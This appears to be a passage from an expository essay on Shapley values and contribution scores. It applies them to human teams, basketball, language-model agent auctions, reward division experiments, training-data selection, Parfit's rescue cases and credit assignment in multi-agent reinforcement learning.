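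The scores are hard to interpret as amounts. They add up to the crowd's IQ, so their average is less than one point per person. Someone with an IQ of 105 gets 105/138, or about 0.76 points, just from the orders in which they arrive first, because the calculation gives an empty crowd an IQ of 0. That zero is arbitrary, since it does not mean the absence of ability. A negative contextual IQ means that the person lowered the crowd's IQ enough in other contexts to more than cancel those points.

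Some of the variation may also come from sampling. The researchers estimated the scores from random orders of arrival, and a rare contribution of 100 points can distort an average of less than one. They recalculated the scores with a different voting rule, which uses a statistical model to give more weight to people who seem reliable. The correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.95. This suggests that most of the differences between people are real, unless both calculations used the same random orders.

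In a reference group of 138, about 90% of the Shapley weight falls on contexts with at least 14 other people, where adding another person barely improves the crowd. An average over small crowds is better suited to choosing a panel of five. The teenagers also answered alone, so the results don't apply to groups whose members can persuade or distract one another.

### The part that goes with the person

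Researchers have to assemble real groups to study people who do talk to one another. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2020) first tested people individually on memorising material, finding the highest point of a hidden mathematical function, and completing patterns. They then randomly assigned these people to groups of three, which worked face to face on similar tasks. The analysis covered 255 people and 343 groups, with each person in three or four groups.

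The researchers predicted each group's score from its members' individual scores and subtracted the prediction from the actual result. For each person, they averaged these differences over all the groups that person had joined. They call someone whose groups consistently scored higher than predicted a "team player".

Some people did seem to have this effect. Replacing an average member with someone one standard deviation better as a team player raised the group's score by 0.127 standard deviations. If there were no such effect, random assignment would produce an estimate that large only about 3% of the time. The same improvement in a member's own skill at the task raised the score by about 0.2 standard deviations, so the team-player effect was roughly 60% as large. Team players tended to be good at recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes, but IQ, personality, education and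 gender did not predict who was a team player.

If the three members' effects are independent, they account for about 3 × 0.127² ≈ 5% of the variation in groups' scores on a task. Without adjustment for skill, the estimated effect of one member was 0.244, so the share is about 18%. The remaining variation includes luck and how particular people worked together, and three or four groups per person are too few to separate the two.

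They are also too few to rate individuals reliably. Weidmann and Deming tested the ratings on a code-breaking task they had not used to calculate them. Among 85 groups, those with better team players did somewhat better, but a relationship that strong would arise by chance about 16% of the time. These figures come from the working paper. The journal version, *Team Players* (Weidmann and Deming, 2021), has the same main conclusions.

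Elbert, Kosse and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Team Success?*, looked for the effect in a far larger data set of 1.6 million matches between teams of two to four players in the online strategy game Age of Empires 2. A matchmaking system forms teams of similar strength, mostly from available players, although friends can join together. The researchers used half of the matches to predict who would win from the players' ratings in solo matches, their speed and their experience. A player's team-player effect was the average difference between the actual results and these predictions.

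They then tested the team-player effect on the other half of the matches. A team whose members' average effect was one standard deviation better than their opponents' had 54% higher odds of winning. In an otherwise even match, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 60%. The same advantage in skill more than doubled the odds. Adding the team-player effect to the prediction raised its fit from 0.074 to 0.100 on a scale of 0 to 1. Both numbers are low partly because the matchmaking system is designed to make every match close.

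The effect predicted new matches, so it is stronger evidence than the laboratory result that part of a person's contribution is stable. Elbert and colleagues interpret that part as social skill, but its makeup is less clear because it includes anything that helps win team matches and doesn't show in solo play, such as being good at supporting an ally's attack. Measuring it also takes many observations. The researchers set a minimum of 25 matches per player, which only 23% of the players met.

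The team-player effect was larger in teams whose members had played together before, and in larger teams. The analysis uses the average effect of a team's members, which complicates the comparison by team size. Raising the average by a given amount takes twice as much total improvement in a team of four as in a team of two, so the average should matter more in larger teams even if each player adds a fixed amount. However, the researchers averaged skill in the same way, and its influence fell as teams grew, so the larger team-player effect may be at least partly real.

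### Why these regressions do not give Shapley values

The basic model in both studies gives each person a fixed amount for tested skill and another for everything else, and adds these up over the team. It is simpler than the term "team player" suggests, because it leaves out whether someone brings out the best in particular colleagues. A group can do better than its members' solo results predict even if each member adds the same amount to every group.

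Weidmann and Deming's estimates compare each person with the other participants, much as value over replacement compares a baseball player with a substitute. When a person was absent, someone else took the third place. The researchers therefore never observed a group of three with one member removed, so the estimates are not averages of marginal contributions either.

The article example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that A, B and C always work in pairs and we compare the average scores of each person's teams, without adjusting for skill:

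| Member | Scores of the member's pairs | Average | Difference from the average of all pairs | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 and 80 | 65 | −5 | 30 |
| B | 50 and 80 | 65 | −5 | 30 |
| C | 80 and 80 | 80 | +10 | 30 |

C ranks first in this comparison because C is the best partner in a team of two. The Shapley value also counts how poorly C performs alone, so all three members tie under it.

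In the example, a stable component is an average across partners. Over a long series of random pairs, C's teams would always average 80 and A's would always average 65, even though A's teams score 50 with B and 80 with C. Likewise, a reliable team-player effect helps predict how someone will do in the next randomly formed team, but it doesn't show that the person would do equally well with any partner. An employer who already knows who the partners will be needs to know how the person does with them.

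### Helping others score

A person can raise a team's output directly or by making colleagues more productive. In *Productivity Spillovers in Team Production* (2015), Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Price tried to separate these two effects in professional basketball, using data on 905,378 possessions and 656 players from NBA games between 2006 and 2009. Their model gives each player separate ratings for scoring, helping teammates score and stopping opponents.

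Because the data record who scored as well as who was on the court, researchers can distinguish scorers from players who create chances for others. Adjusted plus-minus can't make this distinction because it uses only the team's result. Making the distinction also requires players to change teammates.

Improving a player's ability to help others by one standard deviation was worth 63% as much to the team as the same improvement in the player's own scoring. Players with a reputation for selfishness ranked lower once the rankings included help. Yet pay mainly followed players' own scoring and reflected help much less than its effect on results would justify. Arcidiacono and colleagues suggest that this is partly because help is harder to see.

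A player's contribution depends on who the teammates are only if some teammates benefit from the player more than others. Suppose a player scores 2 extra points and enables each of four teammates to score 1 more. That player adds 6 points to any line-up, so the team's value function can still be additive even though the player has a large effect on teammates.

In the basketball model, a player's value depends on the strength of the line-up because the player's help is multiplied by a teammate's own scoring ability. When the researchers used the model to move players between teams, the move that most improved a team was often not the one that maximised the player's own scoring. But the researchers chose to multiply the two, and they assumed that a player is equally helpful to every teammate. The study therefore shows how a player's value could depend on the line-up, but it can't be used to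 identify pairs of players who suit each other unusually well.

As with adjusted plus-minus, the estimates can also be wrong if coaches choose line-ups for reasons that the model misses.

### Agents that learn from one another's plans

A member's contribution can also change when the same members start sharing information. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied four language-model agents that compete for tasks. The agents use Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, often used as a measure of its size). Larger models are more capable but cost more to run.

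For each search or coding task, every agent proposes a short plan. All the agents grade all the plans, and the system chooses the plan with the best balance of expected quality and cost. Only the winning agent carries out its plan. In the full version, the system also keeps a memory of earlier plans and which ones won. Agents cheaper than the provisional winner can consult this memory and submit improved plans.

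The value of a coalition is the system's performance when only those agents take part. Removing an agent removes its plans, its grades and its contributions to the memory. The researchers calculated the Shapley values with and without the memory and reported each agent's share of the total:

| Coding tasks | Memory | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | no | 23.2% | 23.8% | 24.3% | 28.7% |
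| Easiest | yes | 26.2% | 24.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Hardest | no | 0.0% | 9.6% | 24.6% | 65.8% |
| Hardest | yes | 9.3% | 26.5% | 33.8% | 30.4% |

The easiest tasks take a human expert up to six seconds, and the hardest take between 12.5 minutes and an hour. The largest agent's share fell at every level of difficulty, for both coding and search.

On the hardest coding tasks, the largest agent's contribution fell in absolute terms, not just as a share of the total. The reported percentages fit a set of 79 tasks, of which the system solved 19 without the memory and about 21 with it. If a system with no agents solves none, the largest agent's Shapley value fell from about 12.5 solved tasks to about 6.3. Its underlying model did not change, but the memory let smaller agents reuse features of earlier winning plans, which made them better substitutes for the largest agent. The exact shares are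 uncertain because the numbers of solved tasks are small.

The agents' shares also don't match how often the system chose them. On coding tasks with the memory, the smallest agent had between 9% and 26% of the total Shapley value but carried out only about 5% of the tasks. Alazraki and colleagues attribute this to its help in grading plans and adding to the memory.

Another possible reason is that the smallest agent gets a good deal of credit for tasks it could have done without the others, whether or not its grades or plans helped them. With four agents, the Shapley value gives a quarter of its weight to how an agent performs alone, and on the easiest coding tasks, the smallest agent alone solved about 92% as many as the largest. Leave-one-out contributions would separate these explanations better, because they ignore what the smallest agent can do alone.

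### Where adding individual amounts is enough

Simple addition worked best where members contributed separately to a common total, as the enzymes did. It failed where one species needed another to grow. It also fails when members compete for a limited supply, because part of what a newcomer produces replaces what the others would have produced. In a majority vote, a person's effect depends on how close the others are to changing their answer.

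Whether members' contributions are additive depends less on whether the members are bacteria, people or software than on how their work combines. In the study by Yan and colleagues, accurate predictions for software agents that had to divide up landmarks required pair weights, while pair weights barely improved predictions of NBA results. The contributions of bacteria that digested starch were additive or not depending on whether one particular species was present.

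The figures from these studies can't be compared on a single scale of context dependence. The R² of 0.54 measures how well a context's performance predicts what a strain adds to it. The team-player effect of 0.127 measures differences between people after averaging over their groups, so its size doesn't show how much a person's contribution depends on the group.

The evidence about context dependence is much better for bacteria than for human teams. Diaz-Colunga and colleagues could observe each strain in all 128 contexts, whereas the regressions on human teams mostly leave the effects of particular combinations in the residual. Weidmann and Deming had scores for individuals and for groups of three. To measure how much a person's marginal contribution varies, they would also have needed scores for the same people working in pairs, with enough repetitions to distinguish a good partnership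 from luck.

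## What contribution scores can and cannot decide

A, B and C each have a Shapley value of 30. The magazine could use that figure to divide the article's earnings or to choose which two people to keep. A could use it to decide whether to stay on the team. If the members were computer programs, a researcher could use it as a reward in training. Each of these decisions depends on particular values in the original table, which the Shapley value can hide because it averages over all the contexts.

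### Dividing rewards

Suppose an article earns a dollar for each point, so the team has $90 to divide. Any coalition can leave, publish on its own and keep what it earns. If the magazine pays everyone their Shapley value, each person gets $30. A and C then receive $60 together but could earn $80 without B. B and C could also earn $80 without A, and either writer could earn $40 alone.

The *core* is the set of divisions that pay out exactly v(N) and give every coalition S at least v(S), so that no coalition has a reason to leave. For the article, the core is empty because no division of the $90 can satisfy all three pairs. The pairs could earn $50, $80 and $80 on their own, so their payments would need to add up to at least $210. But each person belongs to two pairs, which means the payments to the three pairs always add up to twice $90, or $180.

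The three can make at most $120, with A working alone and B working with C. Any two of them can make $80 without the third, so nobody can keep more than $40 of the $120, and the only division in the core is $40 each. The Shapley values of this new game are $45 each for A and B, the writers, and $30 for C. A and C would get $75 together, which is less than the $80 they could make without B. Dividing by Shapley value can therefore break up a group even when a stable division exists.

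This can't happen in a supermodular game, where no two members are substitutes. In any order of arrival, each member of a coalition S adds at least as much to everyone already there as they would add to the members of S among them. The credits of S's members therefore add up to at least v(S) in every order, and so do their average credits.

A stable division can still be unfair. In Shapley's farming example, the core includes the competitive wages and the Shapley values, but also a division in which the landowner takes the whole crop. The peasants have no reason to leave because they can grow nothing without the land.

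### How people divide joint gains

Three musicians can earn $900 as a trio. The first and second could earn $800 as a duo, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400. None of them can perform alone. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked people with no stake in the result to divide the $900:

| Division | First musician | Second musician | Third musician |
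|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Shapley value | $400 | $300 | $200 |
| The only division in the core | $500 | $300 | $100 |
| Average choice | $374 | $296 | $231 |

The average choice fell between equal shares and the Shapley value. The same was true in six games with different values, where a weighted average of the two accounted for almost all of the variation in the average choices. In the musician stories, the Shapley value had a weight of 0.61 and equal shares had a weight of 0.39.

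Two other versions of the experiment used real money and recipients who were in the room. In one, the recipients answered quiz questions to earn the objects that gave each coalition its value. In the other, they received the same objects at random. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in both, so earning the objects apparently made no difference. But the people dividing the money didn't know how hard the quiz was, and may have seen little merit in passing it.

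People also paid members who contributed nothing. In one story, two musicians could earn $600 with or without the third, so the third's Shapley value is 0. People still gave the third $95 on average. This is the experiment's clearest departure from Shapley's conditions, since the average choices mostly satisfied the other conditions.

Equal shares and Shapley values both give A, B and C $30 each, so any weighted mixture of the two does too. But all of de Clippel and Rozen's games gave individuals a solo value of 0, so their experiments did not test how people treat solo scores of 40, 40 and 10. D'Eon and Larson varied the solo values in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (2020). Online workers divided 60 pieces of gold among three characters in a video game. Equal division was the most common choice in the first experiment, and at least 25 of the 75 participants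 picked it in every game. The most unequal divisions came from games in which the characters differed only in what they could earn alone.

A second experiment, with 74 participants, used games in which dividing the earnings by solo values would give different shares from the Shapley value. In one game, the first character could earn 2 pieces alone and the other two could earn nothing. The first and second characters still had equal Shapley values of 25, because the second earned more with the third than the first did. But most choices in games of this type fell between equal shares and giving everything to the first character. The mixture that fitted de Clippel and Rozen's data did not fit these results.

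People dividing the article's $90 would probably give each writer more than C, although all three have the same Shapley value. They may give extra weight to solo scores because these are easy to attribute to one person, much as basketball pay mostly follows a player's own scoring. A magazine that pays by Shapley value should therefore expect complaints from people who consider the result unfair, as well as from coalitions that could earn more elsewhere.

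These experiments used impartial judges, but team members often have to divide their own earnings. *Self-allocation bias in performance-based cooperative decisions is driven by self-interest* (Zhang, Yong and colleagues, 2026) studied 71 students who judged whether numbers were prime and then divided rewards with a partner. The students saw performance figures that they believed came from this task, but the researchers had set the figures in advance so that the two partners were equal on average. Compared with how they divided money between two strangers, the students favoured themselves with odds ratios of 1.21 to 1.25, roughly the difference between taking half the money and taking 55%.

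The bias was largest when the figures showed that only the partner's work had earned the reward. A further experiment with 62 students separated who had done the work from who would be paid. The students favoured themselves even when dividing money credited to two other people's work, which suggests that they wanted more money, not that they overrated their own work. They did so despite seeing performance figures for both partners, so showing a team its Shapley values might correct mistaken beliefs about who contributed what without removing the bias.

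### Choosing members

If the magazine can keep only two people, their contribution scores don't show which pair would perform best. Each person's contribution score is 30, but a team of A and C scores 80, as does a team of B and C, while A and B together score only 50. If B were the editor and C the second writer, the contribution scores would be the same, but the best pairs would be A with B and B with C.

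Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. They studied how to select training examples for a predictive model, where the usual practice is to keep the examples with the highest Shapley values. For any two teams of the same size from a group of three or more, and for any set of member scores, one value function that produces those scores makes the first team better and another makes the second team better. Someone who knows only the scores therefore can't guarantee a better choice than a coin toss. The same is true of Banzhaf values and leave-one-out contributions.

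This is a worst-case result over all possible value functions, and many real ones are easier. Suppose a group contains k good members and some bad ones, and replacing a bad member with a good one never makes any coalition worse. Then each good member scores at least as high as each bad one, and the k highest scorers form the best team of k, apart from ties. A data set with some wrong labels is often like this, because a correctly labelled example is nearly always at least as useful as a mislabelled one.

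Ranking by score also works for every team size if each member can be assigned a fixed number and a coalition's value depends only on the sum of its members' numbers, never falling as the sum rises. The article's scores don't fit this pattern, because B working alone scores higher than C working alone, but A scores higher with C than with B. They do fit it when converted to pass or fail with a pass mark of 75. If C counts for 2 and each writer for 1, the teams that pass are exactly those with a total of at least 3. The Shapley values are 2/3 for C and 1/6 for each writer, so the two highest scorers are C and one of the writers, and that pair passes. The ranking is reliable here because the pass mark removes the differences between solo scores that caused the conflict.

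Wang and colleagues tested selection by Shapley value on real data sets, both in their original form and with some labels deliberately made wrong. On the original data, the examples with the highest Shapley values did about as well as a random selection of the same size, and much worse than the best of 50,000 random selections. When many labels were wrong, the examples with the highest values matched or beat the best random selection. They judged the selections on the same data they had used to calculate the values, so performance on new data could be lower.

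They also proposed a way to tell in advance whether a ranking will help. Estimating Shapley values already requires evaluating many coalitions, and an analyst can use those results to fit a model in which a coalition's value depends only on the sum of fixed amounts assigned to its members. Across 200 versions of each data set with different shares of wrong labels, selecting data by the ranking worked better when this model fitted well, while results varied widely when it fitted badly. A good fit is therefore a reason to trust the ranking, but a bad fit doesn't prove that the ranking will fail. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) breaks the objective into simpler value functions for which the scores are informative, instead of choosing the top scorers.

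For a small group, the simplest solution is to compare the teams directly. The magazine has already measured all three pairs, so it can hire a pair that scores 80 without using anyone's individual score.

### Scoring a whole group

Another response is to give each possible team a score of its own. Flores, Molina and Tejada (2018), in *The Shapley Group Value*, treat a team as a single member and calculate that member's Shapley value in the resulting game. If A and C become one member, only B is left outside. The pair adds 80 when B is absent and 90 − 40 = 50 when B is present, so its score is 65. All three pairs have this score:

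| Pair | What it adds when the third person is absent | What it adds when the third person is present | Group value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| A and C | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| B and C | 80 | 50 | 65 |

The first column gives the right answer for a magazine that can employ only two people. The group value doesn't help there, because the third person will certainly be absent. The second column is right for an owner who has all three and wants to know which pair would be worst to lose. That pair is A and B, because C can do little without a writer, even though A and B are also the worst pair to hire.

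Flores and colleagues designed their score for cases where the chosen group will act among others whose behaviour is uncertain. One of their examples is a campaign that picks a few people in a social network to spread information. Other people may also start spreading it, but choosing the group that would reach the most people by itself assumes that no one else will. Averaging over what the others might do is reasonable if the Shapley weights roughly match what the campaign expects. The group value also accounts for overlap between the chosen people, which adding their individual scores would miss.

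### Judging one's own impact

People who want to do good face a similar problem when they ask how much of a joint achievement is due to them. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) criticised the "share-of-the-total" view, which divides the benefit equally among those who produced it. He argued that a person should consider what difference an act makes compared with the alternatives.

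In one of Parfit's cases, which Philosophy Now retells, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them all. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people. That person should save the ten, because the other four can save the miners without a fifth. But if all five went to the platform, each person's share would be 20 lives, which makes going there seem better than saving ten.

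The share view can also wrongly imply that someone should leave. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* recounts another of Parfit's cases, in which only four people are available and all four must help to save the hundred. If one of them could save 50 people elsewhere, the share view favors leaving, because that person's share of the rescue is only 25. But leaving would save 50 people and let 100 die. The post also argues that several people can each be responsible for an entire result. If a speaker wins a debate by two judges' votes to one, the speaker and the two judges who voted for them each made the difference.

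*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) is a post for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the ways of helping that do the most good. Sempere defines a person's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with them minus its value without them, which is a leave-one-out contribution. Sempere argues that this measure is misleading when several people are involved, and that Shapley values work better.

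Sempere's case is clearest when people have to decide at the same time. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. A joint project needs both donations and would produce 15 units of good. Each donor could instead fund a separate project that produces 10 units. If each expects the other to support the joint project, each expects to add 15 units by joining and only 10 by funding a separate project. Both therefore choose the joint project and produce 15 units in total, when the separate projects would have produced 20. Each donor's Shapley share of the joint project is only 7.5 units, so donors who compared shares would both fund the separate projects.

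The same comparison gives the wrong advice if one donor has already paid for the joint project and can't get the money back. The second donor can now add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding the separate project. Choosing the separate project because 10 is more than a share of 7.5 would waste the first donation. Sempere considers it an advantage that Shapley values don't depend on who acts first. This is sensible for assigning credit afterwards, but a person deciding what to do next needs to know which decisions are already final.

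One way to repair the method is to treat people whose decisions are final as part of the situation and calculate Shapley values only for those who are still deciding. If only one person is still deciding, that person's Shapley value equals their marginal contribution. People who plan everything together can act as a single member, whose contribution is the whole result. The Shapley value and the marginal contribution are then equal again, and the group only has to find the plan that produces the most good.

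### Five rescuers and two missions

The miners' rescue with five people shows why no share can settle such a choice. In this cooperative game, a coalition has a value of 100 if it has at least four members and 0 otherwise. If all five go to the platform, each has a leave-one-out contribution of 0 and a Shapley value of 20. A person who compares 20 with the 10 lives they could save elsewhere will stay, and the group will save 100 people when it could have saved 110.

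A defender of Shapley values could reply that this value function is incomplete because it leaves out the second mission. Suppose any one of the five could carry out that mission, and a coalition's value is the most lives its members could save by dividing themselves between the two missions. One, two or three people can save 10, four can save 100, and all five can save 110. The five are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 22.

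This correction gives the right total, but everyone has the same score whether they go or stay. The value function already assumes that the group has found the best plan, and the score divides the credit for it. If only one of the five were able to carry out the second mission, that person would score 28 and the others 20.5 each. The higher score reflects a useful extra ability, but it still doesn't compare the results of going and staying. For that, the rescuers have to compare the plans themselves:

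| Number who leave the platform | Miners saved | Others saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Two | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The leave-one-out contribution has a weakness here too. It is 0 for every person on the platform. Each calculation is correct if the other four stay, but if all five people act separately on their own scores, they will all leave and the miners will die. Parfit saw this danger and argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes little or no difference by itself.

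If the rescuers can talk, they should send one person. If they can't, a rescuer has to guess what the others will do. Suppose each of the other four has the same small chance r of leaving, independently of the rest. Leaving saves 10 more people if all four stay, but costs 100 lives if exactly one of them also leaves. It makes no difference if more than one of them leaves. So leaving is better on average only if

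10(1 − r)⁴ > 100 × 4r(1 − r)³

This simplifies to r < 1/41, so a rescuer who thinks any particular colleague has more than about a 2.4% chance of leaving should stay on the platform. The decision depends on that probability, which is not included in any of the scores of 0, 20, 22 or 28.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. It warns that donors who each claim the full benefit will overestimate what they achieved and make worse decisions. Shapley values prevent credit from exceeding the total, which is useful for comparing track records or rewarding several donors after a success. But a donor choosing between two projects needs an estimate of what each choice will add, given how other people are likely to respond. If that estimate is wrong because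 it ignores those responses, dividing it by the number of people involved won't fix it, and the donor should instead correct the estimate to account for them.

### Training agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries different actions and gradually comes to choose those that earn more reward. When several agents work on one task, a researcher can give each agent the group's result as its reward. An agent that did nothing useful is then rewarded whenever the others succeed, so it learns slowly which of its own actions helped.

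David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed *difference rewards* to solve this problem. If G is the group's result, agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, with i's replaced by a fixed default)

If the default is to do nothing, the difference reward is a leave-one-out contribution. The second term of Dᵢ doesn't depend on what agent i does, so if the other agents' actions stay the same, any change in i's behaviour changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. The agent can't improve its own reward by making the group's result worse, and much of the variation caused by other agents cancels out.

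When the other four people on the rescue platform stay, the fifth earns a difference reward of 0 for staying and 110 − 100 = 10 for leaving on the second mission. If two people leave, either can raise the group's result from 10 to 110 by returning, which earns a reward of 100. Agents that repeat the task many times can therefore learn to send one member on the second mission, but real rescuers get only one chance.

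A reward based on the Shapley value lacks this guarantee. Suppose A changes its writing style so that its solo score rises by 12 points, the full team's score falls by 6, and nothing else changes. Both scores have a weight of 1/3 in A's Shapley value, which therefore rises by 4 − 2 = 2 points. Training A on its Shapley value would reinforce a change that harms the team. The difference reward falls by 6, as the team's score does. However, the Shapley value also rewards A for being useful in other teams, which may be worthwhile if the agents will later work in different combinations.

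*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes Shapley values as training rewards for teams of language models. Its method values a coalition by replaying a successful run up to the first turn of an absent agent. The remaining agents then write new messages, and a fixed baseline replaces the absent agents. A judge divides each agent's credit among its messages. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments. It argues that an agent that duplicates another's work will earn almost nothing, but this is not generally true. When the magazine employed C and two identical writers, each writer had a Shapley value of 25, because each could arrive before the other.

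### SHARP and its measured gains

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a training method called SHARP, short for Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy. One language model plays all the roles in a team. As the planner, it divides a question into smaller tasks, and as a worker, it carries out a task with tools such as web search. Each agent's reward combines three parts. The first is 1 if the team's final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second is the agent's own credit, which has the same weight as the first. The third depends on whether the agent used its tools correctly and has a much smaller weight.

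A worker's credit is the result of the run minus the result with that worker's output hidden. Despite the method's name, this is a leave-one-out contribution, not an average over coalitions, so it has the form of a difference reward. A worker gets 1 if its output turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of the workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero.

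The researchers trained the system on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts. They then compared it with other systems on new MuSiQue questions and three further tests of research and web search. These systems all use the same model, Qwen3-8B:

| System | Several agents | Trained | Separate credit for each agent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-Search | no | no | no | 24.77 |
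| Single-agent GRPO | no | yes | no | 27.89 |
| Planner and workers | yes | no | no | 26.34 |
| CARD | yes | yes | no | 28.15 |
| COA | yes | yes | no | 28.90 |
| MATPO | yes | yes | no | 30.81 |
| SHARP | yes | yes | yes | 32.56 |

The paper's headline result is that SHARP gains 23.66% over single-agent systems and 14.05% over multi-agent ones. These figures compare SHARP with the average of each set of baselines, and both sets include an untrained system. The most informative comparison is with MATPO, which also trains a planner and workers but gives them all the same reward for the result. SHARP beats MATPO by 1.75 points, or about 6%.

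SHARP's advantage was 3.76 points on MuSiQue but only 0.19 on FRAMES, a test of factual questions that need several sources. On MuSiQue's 200 questions, that lead is seven or eight more correct answers. Crediting only the planner raised the MuSiQue score from 47.00 to 47.60, crediting only the workers raised it to 48.00, and crediting both raised it to 50.76. The two kinds of credit may reinforce each other, but differences of this size could also be partly chance.

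Calculating the credits roughly doubled the training time for each batch of questions, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained system used about 9% less text to answer a question. If the system answers many questions, this saving could eventually make up for the extra training time.

Credits measured by hiding one worker call at a time cannot show which calls are safe to delete together. Even after training with SHARP, only 12.96% of worker calls turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 4.40% did the opposite. Hiding any one of the remaining calls, which made up more than 80% of the total, made no difference. Some of those calls may have found nothing useful, but others may have found the same fact as another call, so deleting all of them could remove facts that the team needs.
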